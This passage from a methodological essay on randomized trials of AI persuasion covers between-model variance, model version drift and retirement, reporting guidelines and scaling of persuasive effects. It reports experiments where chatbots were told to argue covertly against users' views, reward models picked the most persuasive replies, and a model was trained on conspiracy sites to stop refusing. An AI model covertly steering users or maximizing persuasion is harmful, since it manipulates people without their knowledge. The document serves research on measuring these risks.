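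Researchers often ignore the second factor and analyse only the variation between people. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) used well-known data sets to show how badly this can bias the results. The therapists are the closest parallel to AI models. If one gifted therapist delivers a new therapy to a thousand patients, the trial shows precisely how well that therapist's patients do, but it cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of the therapist.

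An invented trial shows how much this matters. It has 2,000 people in the persuaded group and 2,000 in the control group, and their opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points. The true effects of the models in the class also vary, with a standard deviation, tau, of 1.5 points. If k models share the persuaded group equally, the variance of the estimated average for the class is

tau²/k + 20²/2,000 + 20²/2,000.

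With one model, the variance is 2.25 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.65. Its square root, 1.63 points, is the standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate. To predict the effect of a new model from the same class, researchers must add another tau² to the variance, because the new model will also differ from the average.

| Design | Standard error for the class average | Prediction error for a new model |
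|---|---|---|
| One model, 2,000 people per group | 1.63 | 2.21 |
| One model, 8,000 people per group | 1.53 | 2.14 |
| Six models sharing the persuaded group, 2,000 people per group | 0.88 | 1.74 |

Recruiting four times as many people for a one-model trial barely reduces the standard error, which could not fall below 1.5 even with an unlimited number of people. Dividing the original 2,000 persuaded people among six models cuts the standard error almost in half.

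Predicting a new model's effect remains difficult with any design. If the six-model trial finds an average effect of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 8.3 to 11.7. The prediction interval, the range in which a new model's effect is expected to fall, runs from 6.6 to 13.4. Testing more models would narrow the prediction interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from how much the new model differs from the average.

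Researchers who ignore tau will also report effects for the class that don't exist. Suppose the true average for the class is zero. A researcher who tests one model and considers only the variation between people will calculate a standard error of 0.63 and report an effect whenever the estimate is more than 1.24 points from zero. This should happen in 5% of trials, but with a tau of 1.5 it happens in about 45%. With 8,000 people per group it happens in about 69%, because the extra people reduce the standard error but not the difference between that model's effect and the class average.

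Researchers also cannot detect this problem from a one-model trial. It produces only one effect, so they cannot estimate tau, the spread of effects across models, and have to borrow a value from other trials or guess. A trial with six models allows a rough estimate. With about 333 people per model, if the six results varied exactly as much as expected, the 95% confidence interval for tau would run from about 0.4 to 4.4 points.

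All of this assumes the tested models resemble a random sample from the class, which is only loosely true. Six snapshots from one developer share much of their training, so they provide less information than six models from different companies. A far more capable successor doesn't belong to the class, so predicting its effect requires estimating how effects change with capability.

According to *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, researchers who repeat a study should use a new but comparable set of stimuli, and often a larger one. A replication of a persuasion trial should therefore use new models, and often more of them, as well as new people. Rerunning an old model alongside the new ones helps to show what caused any difference in results.

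Testing a principle can make prediction easier. Suppose 2,000 people talk to six models instructed to supply facts, and another 2,000 talk to the same models without that instruction. Differences in the models' general persuasiveness cancel out, leaving the variation in how much the instruction helps each model. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the prediction error for a new model is 0.83 instead of 1.74. The 0.5 is an assumption, and the advantage disappears if the instruction helps some models far more than others.

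### Whether old results set a minimum for new models

A common defence of trials on older models is that their results are conservative, because a stronger model can presumably do at least as much harm as a weaker one. However, a null result doesn't set an upper limit on the harm later models could do, because a stronger model may succeed where the weaker one failed.

A null result for one model doesn't rule out an effect for another, even one of similar ability. If the hypothetical trial with one model and 2,000 people per group finds an effect of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval for that model runs from −1.2 to 1.2 points, but the prediction interval for another model in the same class runs from −4.3 to 4.3 points.

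The point about floors holds for capacity, meaning what a model can do for someone determined to persuade with it. A more capable model can usually produce arguments at least as good as its predecessor's, and if the older model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with a copy can keep using it. But the floor can drop if people become warier of chatbots or have already heard the arguments.

Even when a trial gives a lower bound on what later models can do, those models may be less willing to do it. GPT-5.2 is more capable than GPT-4o, but it reduced belief in theories that GPT-4o had successfully promoted. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* treats willingness to attempt persuasion as a separate risk factor, which most evaluations neglect because they measure only success. It also notes that an attempt that fails in a test could still create doubt or influence vulnerable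 people whom the test did not include.

Researchers can report how often the model attempts persuasion alongside the average effect of being assigned to that model. Analysing only the conversations in which the model complied undoes the random assignment. If a model refuses to argue for the most outlandish theories, the remaining conversations are about more plausible ones, but no matching conversations are removed from the control group. A better way to measure a model's capacity to persuade is to randomly assign some participants to a version with weaker safeguards, as Costello and colleagues did with GPT-4o in one of their experiments.

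What the trial should estimate depends on the decision it will inform. Someone planning for a hostile government or a well-funded fraud ring needs to know how well the model can persuade and deceive, while someone asking what will happen to ordinary users needs to know how it behaves with its safeguards on.

### Outcome, dose and setting

The treatment is only one part of the estimand, and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how much the other parts can matter. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot instructed to argue covertly against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third used the same chatbot as the second, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

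Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On the study's five-point scale, these are shifts of 0.05 and 0.49, or roughly 1 and 12 points on a 0–100 scale. The open conversation therefore had about the same effect as the conversations in earlier laboratory trials.

The choice of outcome affects how large the gap looks. The open conversation shifted the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points, while covert persuasion shifted it by an estimated 1 point. A vote counts only the people who change sides, so a modest shift in opinion can move many votes if many people are already close to switching sides. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so by itself it doesn't establish that covert persuasion changed any votes.

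The dose was also very different. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered it. When the subject came up, the sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

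Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If hearing an argument had moved them as much as the open conversation did (0.36 standard deviations), the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, about five times the observed effect. If the instruction affected opinion only through those arguments, the estimated effect on people who heard one because of their assignment is the observed effect divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations.

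Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. People answered the questions right after the open conversation, but the covert arguments could have come weeks earlier. Among participants whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing an argument was twice as large, at 0.14 standard deviations. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because it selects people by what they did after random assignment.

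### Whether laboratory effects appear in the world

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. They cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, just before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Simon takes a similar view. He accepts that chatbots are persuasive but thinks it is harder to get people's attention in the first place.

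The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), which found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. This answers the objection that people in experiments only say they have changed their minds, but not the objection about attention, because the experiment arranged the conversations and the AI didn't have to attract people to them.

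The eight-week experiment also does not show what a determined company could achieve. The researchers made persuasion easier than it would normally be by choosing an issue on which few people have firm views and paying participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive material, all of which made persuasion harder.

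A company that pushed harder might also lose users. Even with this restraint, people who used the covert chatbot rated it more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

The two sides are largely measuring different things. The effect on a population depends on how many people have a persuasive conversation and how much each conversation changes their minds. Laboratory trials measure only the second. The covert result is the better guide to the effect of a company secretly steering its users. The laboratory result is closer for a campaign that openly invites voters to chat, although the campaign still has to pay to reach them. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including this expense, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

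Researchers should estimate reach and effect separately because they go out of date for different reasons. A new model may suddenly change the effect of a conversation. Reach depends more on people's habits, and it could grow without any new model if more people start asking chatbots about politics.

### Writing down the scope

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers many of these choices in a checklist of 33 guidelines. The guidelines include choosing one main outcome in advance, justifying the control condition, recording how much of the treatment people received and stating where the findings should not be applied. As the paper acknowledges, nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, so they are best treated as a list of things to consider.

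For example, the guidelines suggest a default for trials in areas with no earlier results, which is to plan for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations with a strict significance threshold of 0.005. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial would need about 300 people per group if the effect were 0.3, and about 23,000 per group if it were the covert effect of 0.034, before any gain in precision from using participants' earlier answers. A trial planned with the default would therefore suit an open conversation but would almost certainly miss the effect of a covert one.

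The guidelines also provide a sentence with blanks for the people, the AI condition, the effect, the outcome, the comparison, the period and the limits of the claim. Filled in for the covert part of the eight-week experiment, it might read:

> The trial ran for eight weeks in August and September 2026 among registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who were paid to use a chatbot regularly. Being assigned a version instructed to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income changed their opinion of it by an estimated 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from just below 0 to 0.069), compared with being assigned the same chatbot without that instruction. More evidence is needed to generalize beyond this issue, this instruction and this mix of DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

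The sentence has no blank for differences between models, so researchers testing a whole class of models should add one. For the invented six-model trial, they would report an average effect of 10 points, with a confidence interval of 8.3 to 11.7 for that average and a prediction interval of 6.6 to 13.4 for the effect of another model of the same kind.

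## Keeping the tested model fixed and recorded

Participants talk to whichever version of the model the provider is running that day, which may not be the one the researchers set out to study. If the provider replaces the model during the trial, the harm to the results depends on which participants use the new version.

Suppose a trial recruits steadily for ten weeks and the provider changes the model version after the sixth, so about 60% of participants talk to the old version and 40% to the new one. If the old version has an effect of 8.6 points and the new one 11.8, close to the figures for the two versions of GPT-4o, the trial's estimate is 0.6 × 8.6 + 0.4 × 11.8 = 9.9 points, which is not the effect of either version. The comparison with the control group is still fair, because both groups joined over the same ten weeks, but the estimate depends on when the provider switches. If the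 switch had come after two weeks, the estimate would have been 11.2 points.

A change that reaches the groups unequally does more damage. Suppose the same trial compares two sets of instructions that work equally well, but recruits most of the first group early and most of the second late. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second get the old version, their average effects are 9.2 and 11.2 points. The second set of instructions then seems about 2 points better, and recruiting more people in the same way would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning people in small blocks, so that every group grows at the same rate.

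Providers also release some updates gradually, for example to paying subscribers first. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable overall, but subscribers might look easier to persuade than other people only because they talked to a newer model.

### How much a model can change under one name

Paskov and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the policy institute RAND, held 16 interviews in July and August 2025 after approaching 53 people. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants, and raised nine kinds of problem. The team classed only one as specific to language models: the treatment can change during the study without anyone telling the researchers. Health app developers also dealt with changing software, but they usually chose when to update it.

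While planning a cybersecurity study, one interviewee's team noticed that publicly available models could run code and install software. Later the team began to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model", and they no longer had access to the earlier version. This is one person's account and doesn't include a count of refusals, but other researchers have measured changes of this kind.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. The share of questions GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1% for opinion-survey questions and from 21% to 5% for sensitive questions.

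Some of the apparent losses of ability were changes in how the model responded. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed instead rose from 52% to 70%. But in a persuasion trial, a change in how the model responds can alone change the result, because the treatment includes how readily and at what length the model argues.

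More recently, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots' replies to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. It compared its own results from October 2025 with a run of the same 14 scenarios from August 2025. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing. By October the balance had reversed, although both runs used the same model name. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, so a change in the test itself probably doesn't explain the reversal.

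None of these cases shows that a dated snapshot changed after its release. Chen and colleagues compared two different snapshots. Kirgis and colleagues used a model name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can point at newer versions. The cybersecurity team seems to have used whatever model was public at the time. The evidence for choosing a dated snapshot is therefore much stronger than the evidence that snapshots drift.

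Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted more help from providers. Their proposals included guaranteeing a fixed version for the length of a study, giving version numbers to whole configurations as well as models, and letting researchers use older snapshots in a controlled environment. Providers would have to carry out these proposals, but only one of the 16 interviewees worked for an AI company.

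### Fixing the model and everything around it

Researchers can do much of the work themselves. The steps below are in chronological order. Some steps make the trial less realistic, because the public uses a product that keeps changing.

| Step | Cost in realism |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose a dated snapshot, or run a model with downloadable weights | The public may be using a different version |
| 2. Fix and archive the system prompt, sampling settings, tools and filters | Participants miss features of the real product, such as memory of past chats |
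| 3. Save the model name that comes back with every reply | None, but consumer apps may not provide it |
| 4. Send the same test prompts every day | None, because participants never see them |
| 5. Decide in advance what to do if the model changes or disappears | None until it happens, but stopping early leaves out the version people use next |
| 6. If the trial needs two versions, randomly assign people to both over the same period | Providers, not lotteries, normally decide who gets which version |

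Researchers should check whether a model name without a date refers to a single fixed version. Some undated names are switched to newer versions over time, but the names of Anthropic's recent models, such as claude-sonnet-5, have no date. A model that researchers run on their own computers is safer still, because nobody else can change or retire it. If they rent the same model from a hosting company, they should ask how the company runs it, since some hosts save money by storing the weights less precisely, which can alter the output.

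Using a fixed snapshot can have a serious drawback, because the public may lose access to a model that researchers can still test. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available through its API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. A trial of GPT-4o that summer could have kept its treatment stable while testing a model that most ChatGPT users could no longer choose.

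The API and the app can also behave differently when they supposedly run the same model. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and ChatGPT showed more harmful behaviour than the API, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction to API results. The comparison is based on 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface.

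Sampling settings control how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The best known is temperature, and higher values give more varied text. Researchers used to record the temperature and keep it constant, but this is no longer always possible. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. Researchers testing Claude therefore need to record the API version as well as the model, and to state that they used the provider's own setting.

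Researchers should also fix and record any other models the study uses, such as automated graders. Kirgis and colleagues graded replies using both human graders and the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5. OpenAI is due to shut down that snapshot on 11 December 2026, so a team repeating the study after that will probably need a different automated grader. If the full transcripts are kept, a new grader can at least score the old conversations.

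### Detecting a silent change

The model name returned with each reply is only what the provider chooses to report, and it may stay the same when a filter becomes stricter. The procedure therefore includes daily test prompts. These should go through the same system prompt, filters and account as the participants' messages, and make the same kind of request, such as asking for an argument for one of the positions in the trial.

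Models answer differently each time, so a difference between Monday's and Tuesday's replies doesn't prove that anything changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) starts by comparing an unchanged model with itself. The difference between two sets of its answers should average zero, and the spread around zero measures the noise. Chen and colleagues had done a simple version of this with GPT-3.5. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of survey answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed, far more than chance would produce.

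Kaplan also asks identical questions before and after a suspected change, compares the answers question by question, and states how large a shift the test could have missed. For two of the traits he tested, he used 30 questions with six wordings each. He counted the six wordings as one question in the statistics because a model tends to answer them alike. The test could detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the tested model, not from the AI judge that scored the answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

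In a preliminary run by Kaplan, an average over seven traits stayed the same although some individual traits changed, so a persuasion trial should track refusals, length and accuracy separately. He also trained a model on varying amounts of harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. Researchers should therefore run daily tests with the same reasoning setting as the trial and, if possible, a second set with reasoning off. Kaplan changed two small models on purpose, so his results don't show how well the method detects a provider's ordinary updates.

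Suppose a team sends 200 test prompts a day to a model that normally refuses 5% of them. If the replies are independent, the difference between two days has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A rise in refusals to 15% would be obvious, but a rise to 7% would probably go unnoticed until the team compared whole weeks, which lowers the standard error to 0.8 percentage points.

A change too small to notice may also have little effect on the results. If a completed conversation moves opinion by 10 points and a refusal doesn't move it at all, a rise in refusals from 5% to 7% lowers the average effect only from 9.5 to 9.3 points. A rise to 15% lowers it to 8.5 points.

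Daily testing also produces false alarms. With the usual 5% threshold, a team that tests an unchanged model for 60 days should expect about three. Acting only on alarms that occur two days in a row reduces the expected number to about 0.15, but delays the response to a real change by a day.

### Planning for retirement

Providers announce model retirements in advance, but the notice period may be shorter than the trial. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three months for specialised ones, including the chat versions that most closely resemble ChatGPT. OpenAI may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice, and it reserves the right to give less notice for safety or legal reasons.

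If Anthropic announced a model's retirement on the first day of a trial, an eight-week trial would just fit into the notice period, but a ten-week trial would not. A follow-up survey could still run months later, because it needs only the participants. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, which is more useful for planning. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two models in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, will stay available until at least 30 June 2027 on the platforms Anthropic runs. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host.

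The policies also change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice, so a team that relied on it and did not check again could have lost its model four months sooner than expected. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, which is half the minimum notice in its policy for generally available models. Hackenburg and colleagues and Costello and colleagues both tested this snapshot, so anyone who wants to run it alongside newer models has little time left. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

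Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models deprives researchers of ones they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It says it retires them because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. It has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases and hopes to make retired models available again someday, but until then outside researchers can't use them.

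The protocol should specify what will happen if the model changes or disappears. A sensible rule is to include in the main result only people assigned while the original snapshot was running, and to count anyone assigned later towards a separate result. The same cut-off date should apply to every group, including the control group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends checking how far the conclusions depend on any change to the system during the study.

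Stopping early is usually better than continuing and getting a more precise estimate that averages the effects of two different models, because the loss of precision is modest. If a trial planned for 2,000 people per group stops at 1,200, and opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between groups rises from 0.63 to 0.82 points.

Sometimes a trial needs both versions, perhaps because the public is moving from one to the other. Running the old version first and the new one afterwards would mix the difference between them with the effects of other changes in the meantime, such as the news. Randomly assigning people to one version or the other over the same weeks avoids this. With 500 people on each version and the same standard deviation of 20, the estimated difference between versions has a standard error of 1.26 points, and the trial has about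 a 72% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.2 points. Researchers can then report both effects and calculate the average effect for any mix of the two versions. In a trial with several waves, they can also keep one unchanged model in every wave for comparison.

### When one model hands over to another

Automatic routing, such as from Claude Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, is harder to control than model retirement because a participant's message can trigger it. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI routes particularly sensitive ChatGPT conversations to reasoning models, and that researchers cannot test this automatically at scale.

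Routing can affect the groups in a trial differently even if nobody changes the model. An argument about vaccines is more likely to set off a safeguard than a control conversation about autumn. Dropping the rerouted conversations would undo the random assignment, just as dropping refusals would.

The right setup depends on the estimand. A trial of one model snapshot needs to connect to that snapshot with no fallback to another model, or at least record which model wrote each reply. In a trial of a service, routing is part of the treatment, and switching it off would make the result less relevant to users. But testing the real app is slow. Kirgis and colleagues completed 28 conversations in ChatGPT, and research assistants had to copy every message across by hand.

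### What the reporting guidelines require

Medical researchers have had guidelines for trials of AI since September 2020. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (SPIRIT-AI) covers the protocol written before a trial. It recommends that researchers state which version of the AI they will use, whether earlier studies used the same one, and what has changed since and why. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (CONSORT-AI) covers the published report. It adds 14 items to the general reporting standard for randomized trials, including the version used. The accompanying explanation also calls for reporting any change of version during the trial.

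These guidelines were written mainly with software that detects and diagnoses disease in mind. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* acknowledged that neither guideline yet covered systems that keep learning, which it considered unlikely to cause problems at the time. A version number may be enough to identify a program that only reads X-rays, but it gives much less information about a general-purpose chatbot, which a new system prompt can turn from an assistant into an advocate.

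*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, the sampling settings or the way participants reached the model. It does have an item on how researchers handled poor-quality input, which makes sense for blurred scans but has no obvious equivalent when participants type whatever they like. None of the trial reports to which that item applied fully met it.

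Researchers often leave out even what the guidelines request. Of the 74 reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed, 23% fully met the item on versions and 27% gave the system prompt. A report that named the version but didn't say whether it had changed would not count towards the 23%. Still, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, an earlier review of 65 trials, found a similar figure of 20%. Only nine reports cited CONSORT-AI, and they were not clearly better on this item.

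Persuasion trials outside medicine don't have to follow either guideline, but the version item is a reasonable place to start. Researchers should also report the full system prompt, the sampling and reasoning settings, the app or API version, any filters or routing, the dates of the first and last conversations, and the results of the daily tests. Some will hesitate to publish a prompt that makes a model deceive people effectively. For such sensitive details, Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which the public report describes the method and approved researchers can see the rest.

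## Relating the size of the effect to model capability

Researchers can use a trial of several comparable models to predict the effect of another model like them, but the next generation will probably be more capable than any model in the trial. To predict its effect, researchers need to know how effects have grown as models improved. They can estimate this by testing models of very different capability and fitting a line through the results.

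### Fitting the line

Researchers start by choosing a capability index, a number that places every model on one scale. A common choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model. They then randomly assign participants to one of the models or to a control group, estimate each model's persuasive effect and fit this equation:

effect = intercept + slope × capability + model-specific deviation + sampling error

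The intercept is the expected effect of a model that scores zero on the index, and the slope is how much the expected effect grows with each one-unit increase in the index. The model-specific deviation is the gap between a model's true effect and the line. A model's true effect might be two points above the line because its developer trained it to give long, detailed answers, which the index doesn't capture. Sampling error is the gap between the model's true effect and the trial's estimate of it.

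The result is a capability-indexed effect size, which gives the effect as a function of capability instead of as one number for one model. Researchers should report the slope, the range of capability they tested, the between-model variation left over (tau, which here is the standard deviation of the model-specific deviations) and a prediction interval for an untested model. The variance of a forecast for one new model is

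(standard error of the line at that capability)² + tau².

As with comparable models, testing more people and more models shrinks the first term but not the second, which comes from the new model's own deviation. If tau is 1.3 points, the 95% prediction interval extends at least 1.96 × 1.3 = 2.5 points on either side of the forecast, even with millions of participants. Only an index that explains more of the differences between models would lower that minimum.

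The choice of models also affects how precisely researchers can estimate the slope. Suppose tau is 1.3 and each model's estimated effect has a standard error of 0.5. Six models spaced evenly over a tenfold range of compute give a slope with a standard error of about 1.7 points per tenfold increase, which is too large to reliably distinguish a true slope of 1.6 from zero. Even unlimited participants would only reduce the standard error to about 1.6. Spacing six models over a ten-thousandfold range would reduce it to 0.4, but the trial would then have to include weak models, and a line that fits them may not fit the strongest ones.

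### Seventeen models on one line

The fullest use of this method is the *Levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Its three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. The analysis of capability used 17 of the models, whose compute ranged from about 7 × 10²¹ operations for a small Qwen model to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3.

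Ten of the 17 models were open, and the researchers post-trained each of them on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations. Differences among these ten therefore can't come from post-training. The other seven, including the GPT models and Grok 3, had whatever post-training their developers gave them.

The researchers estimated each model's effect against the control group in the same experiment, then regressed the effects on the logarithm of compute, with a separate intercept for each experiment. A straight line on this scale means diminishing returns, because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the effect. The researchers also tried a flexible curve, but across all the models it predicted results left out of the fit no better than the straight line did.

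| Models | Points added by a tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten with the same post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven with their developers' post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The last interval includes both zero and 1.83, so compute may still matter for commercial models. In a direct comparison, though, the slope was 1.39 points flatter (0.11 to 2.72) for the developers' models than for the uniformly trained ones. This is most likely because developers' post-training varies so much that it obscures the effect of compute. For example, the trial included two versions of Qwen1.5-72B with the same compute. The version the researchers post-trained had an effect of 6.26 points, and the developer's chat version had an effect of 8.68.

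The published effects also allow a rough estimate of tau. The 22 estimates (some models were in more than one experiment) scatter around the overall line more than sampling error can explain, and the excess corresponds to a tau of about 1.3 points. For the ten uniformly trained models, tau is about 0.7 points.

These figures make the forecast for a future model quite imprecise. The fitted effect for the frontier of early 2025 was 10.6 points, and the line predicts 12.2 points for a model with ten times as much compute. Allowing for a tau of 1.3 and uncertainty about the line, the 95% prediction interval runs from roughly 9 to 15 points. This range includes the early 2025 figure, so the effect may not increase.

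The two snapshots of GPT-4o show how far post-training can move a model off the line. Their estimated compute was the same, but the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version (2.91 to 4.09). That figure includes conversations in which the researchers had modified the snapshots to make them more persuasive. Between the unmodified snapshots the difference was 3.15 points, about the same as the 3.19 points the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

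### Training, instructions and personal data

The study also measured the effect of trying to make a model more persuasive. In one method, fine-tuning, the researchers trained a model further on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations so that it would imitate them. Another method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

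| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with developers' models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, with open models | 0.26 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalization | 0.43 | 8.5 |

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in their preprint that the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had about fifty times as much compute. A forecast based on compute alone would not have predicted this.

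Instructions could also make a model less persuasive. The second-best of the eight strategies added 1.37 points to the effect of telling the model to be persuasive, but moral reframing and deep canvassing, which work for human canvassers, reduced that effect. Personalization never added more than a point, whether the researchers put the person's details in the prompt or used them in training.

Elicitation means using prompting, tuning and tools to bring out what a model can do. To see how much it could achieve in total, the researchers picked the most promising combinations of model, instructions, training and personalization, then measured their effect using data that had played no part in the selection. The effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. On the fitted line, that 6.5-point difference corresponds to a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. If one team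 put more effort into elicitation than another, their results for the same snapshot could therefore differ by more than the results of trials on models several generations apart.

It is less clear which kind of training matters most. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in stages and had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The first stage used conspiracy websites, mainly to stop the model refusing. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments then increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained the model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03, which could easily be chance.

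Imitating persuasive examples therefore worked in this study and did almost nothing in the *Levers* study. This may be because a model that has just been trained on conspiracy websites has more to learn about arguing than one trained on ordinary conversations. The final stage also reused the data from the stage before, so it had little to add. This study was not preregistered, and its GPT-4 texts had no more effect than neutral ones, which is hard to reconcile with most other research. This evidence doesn't justify adding a fixed amount to a forecast for persuasion training.

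### Diminishing returns for single messages

In an earlier study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fitted the same kind of line to written messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten US issues and showed them to people in a survey experiment with 25,982 participants. They measured capability by the number of parameters, the learned numbers inside a model.

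The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reports that a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points (0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size, or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase in size. The strongest commercial models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model a small fraction of their size.

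This study and the *Levers* study both found that larger models were more persuasive. Both fitted a straight line against a logarithm, which implies diminishing returns. The slope for messages is at least as steep as the one for conversations, although the two aren't strictly comparable. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a tenfold increase in parameters often takes more than ten times the compute.

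The message study found a reason to expect persuasiveness to plateau as models get larger. The researchers scored whether each message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 were not persuasive at all, and once the analysis adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. The best models already had perfect scores. Larger models may therefore have been more persuasive mainly because small ones often failed to write a proper argument. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so the result is only suggestive.

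If the explanation is right, a line fitted to results that include very weak models will overstate what further scaling will add. The same could apply to conversations. The two smallest models in the *Levers* study moved opinion by only 1.2 and 1.7 points, and their results affect the slope fitted to the whole range.

The preprint also estimates tau, the standard deviation of the models' effects after adjusting for size, at 0.98 points (0.11 to 1.77). The effects of individual messages varied much more, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points, so a trial that shows everyone the same message from a model is a poor test of that model. The slope also differed between issues and was shallower for affirmative action than for veterans' healthcare.

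### When the person limits the gain

Work tasks are a useful comparison because the model's output and the person's result can both be graded. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned 300 professional translators to one of 13 models or to no AI. With each tenfold increase in the model's compute, translators finished 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time per tenfold increase, while fast ones saved 4.9%, so the average gain per tenfold increase would change if a later trial recruited more skilled people.

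In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or none. He related the time tasks took to each model's release date and compute. Tasks took 8% less time for each year later that a model was released, a statistically significant reduction. They took about 6% less time for each tenfold increase in compute, but the p-value of 0.31 implies a confidence interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more.

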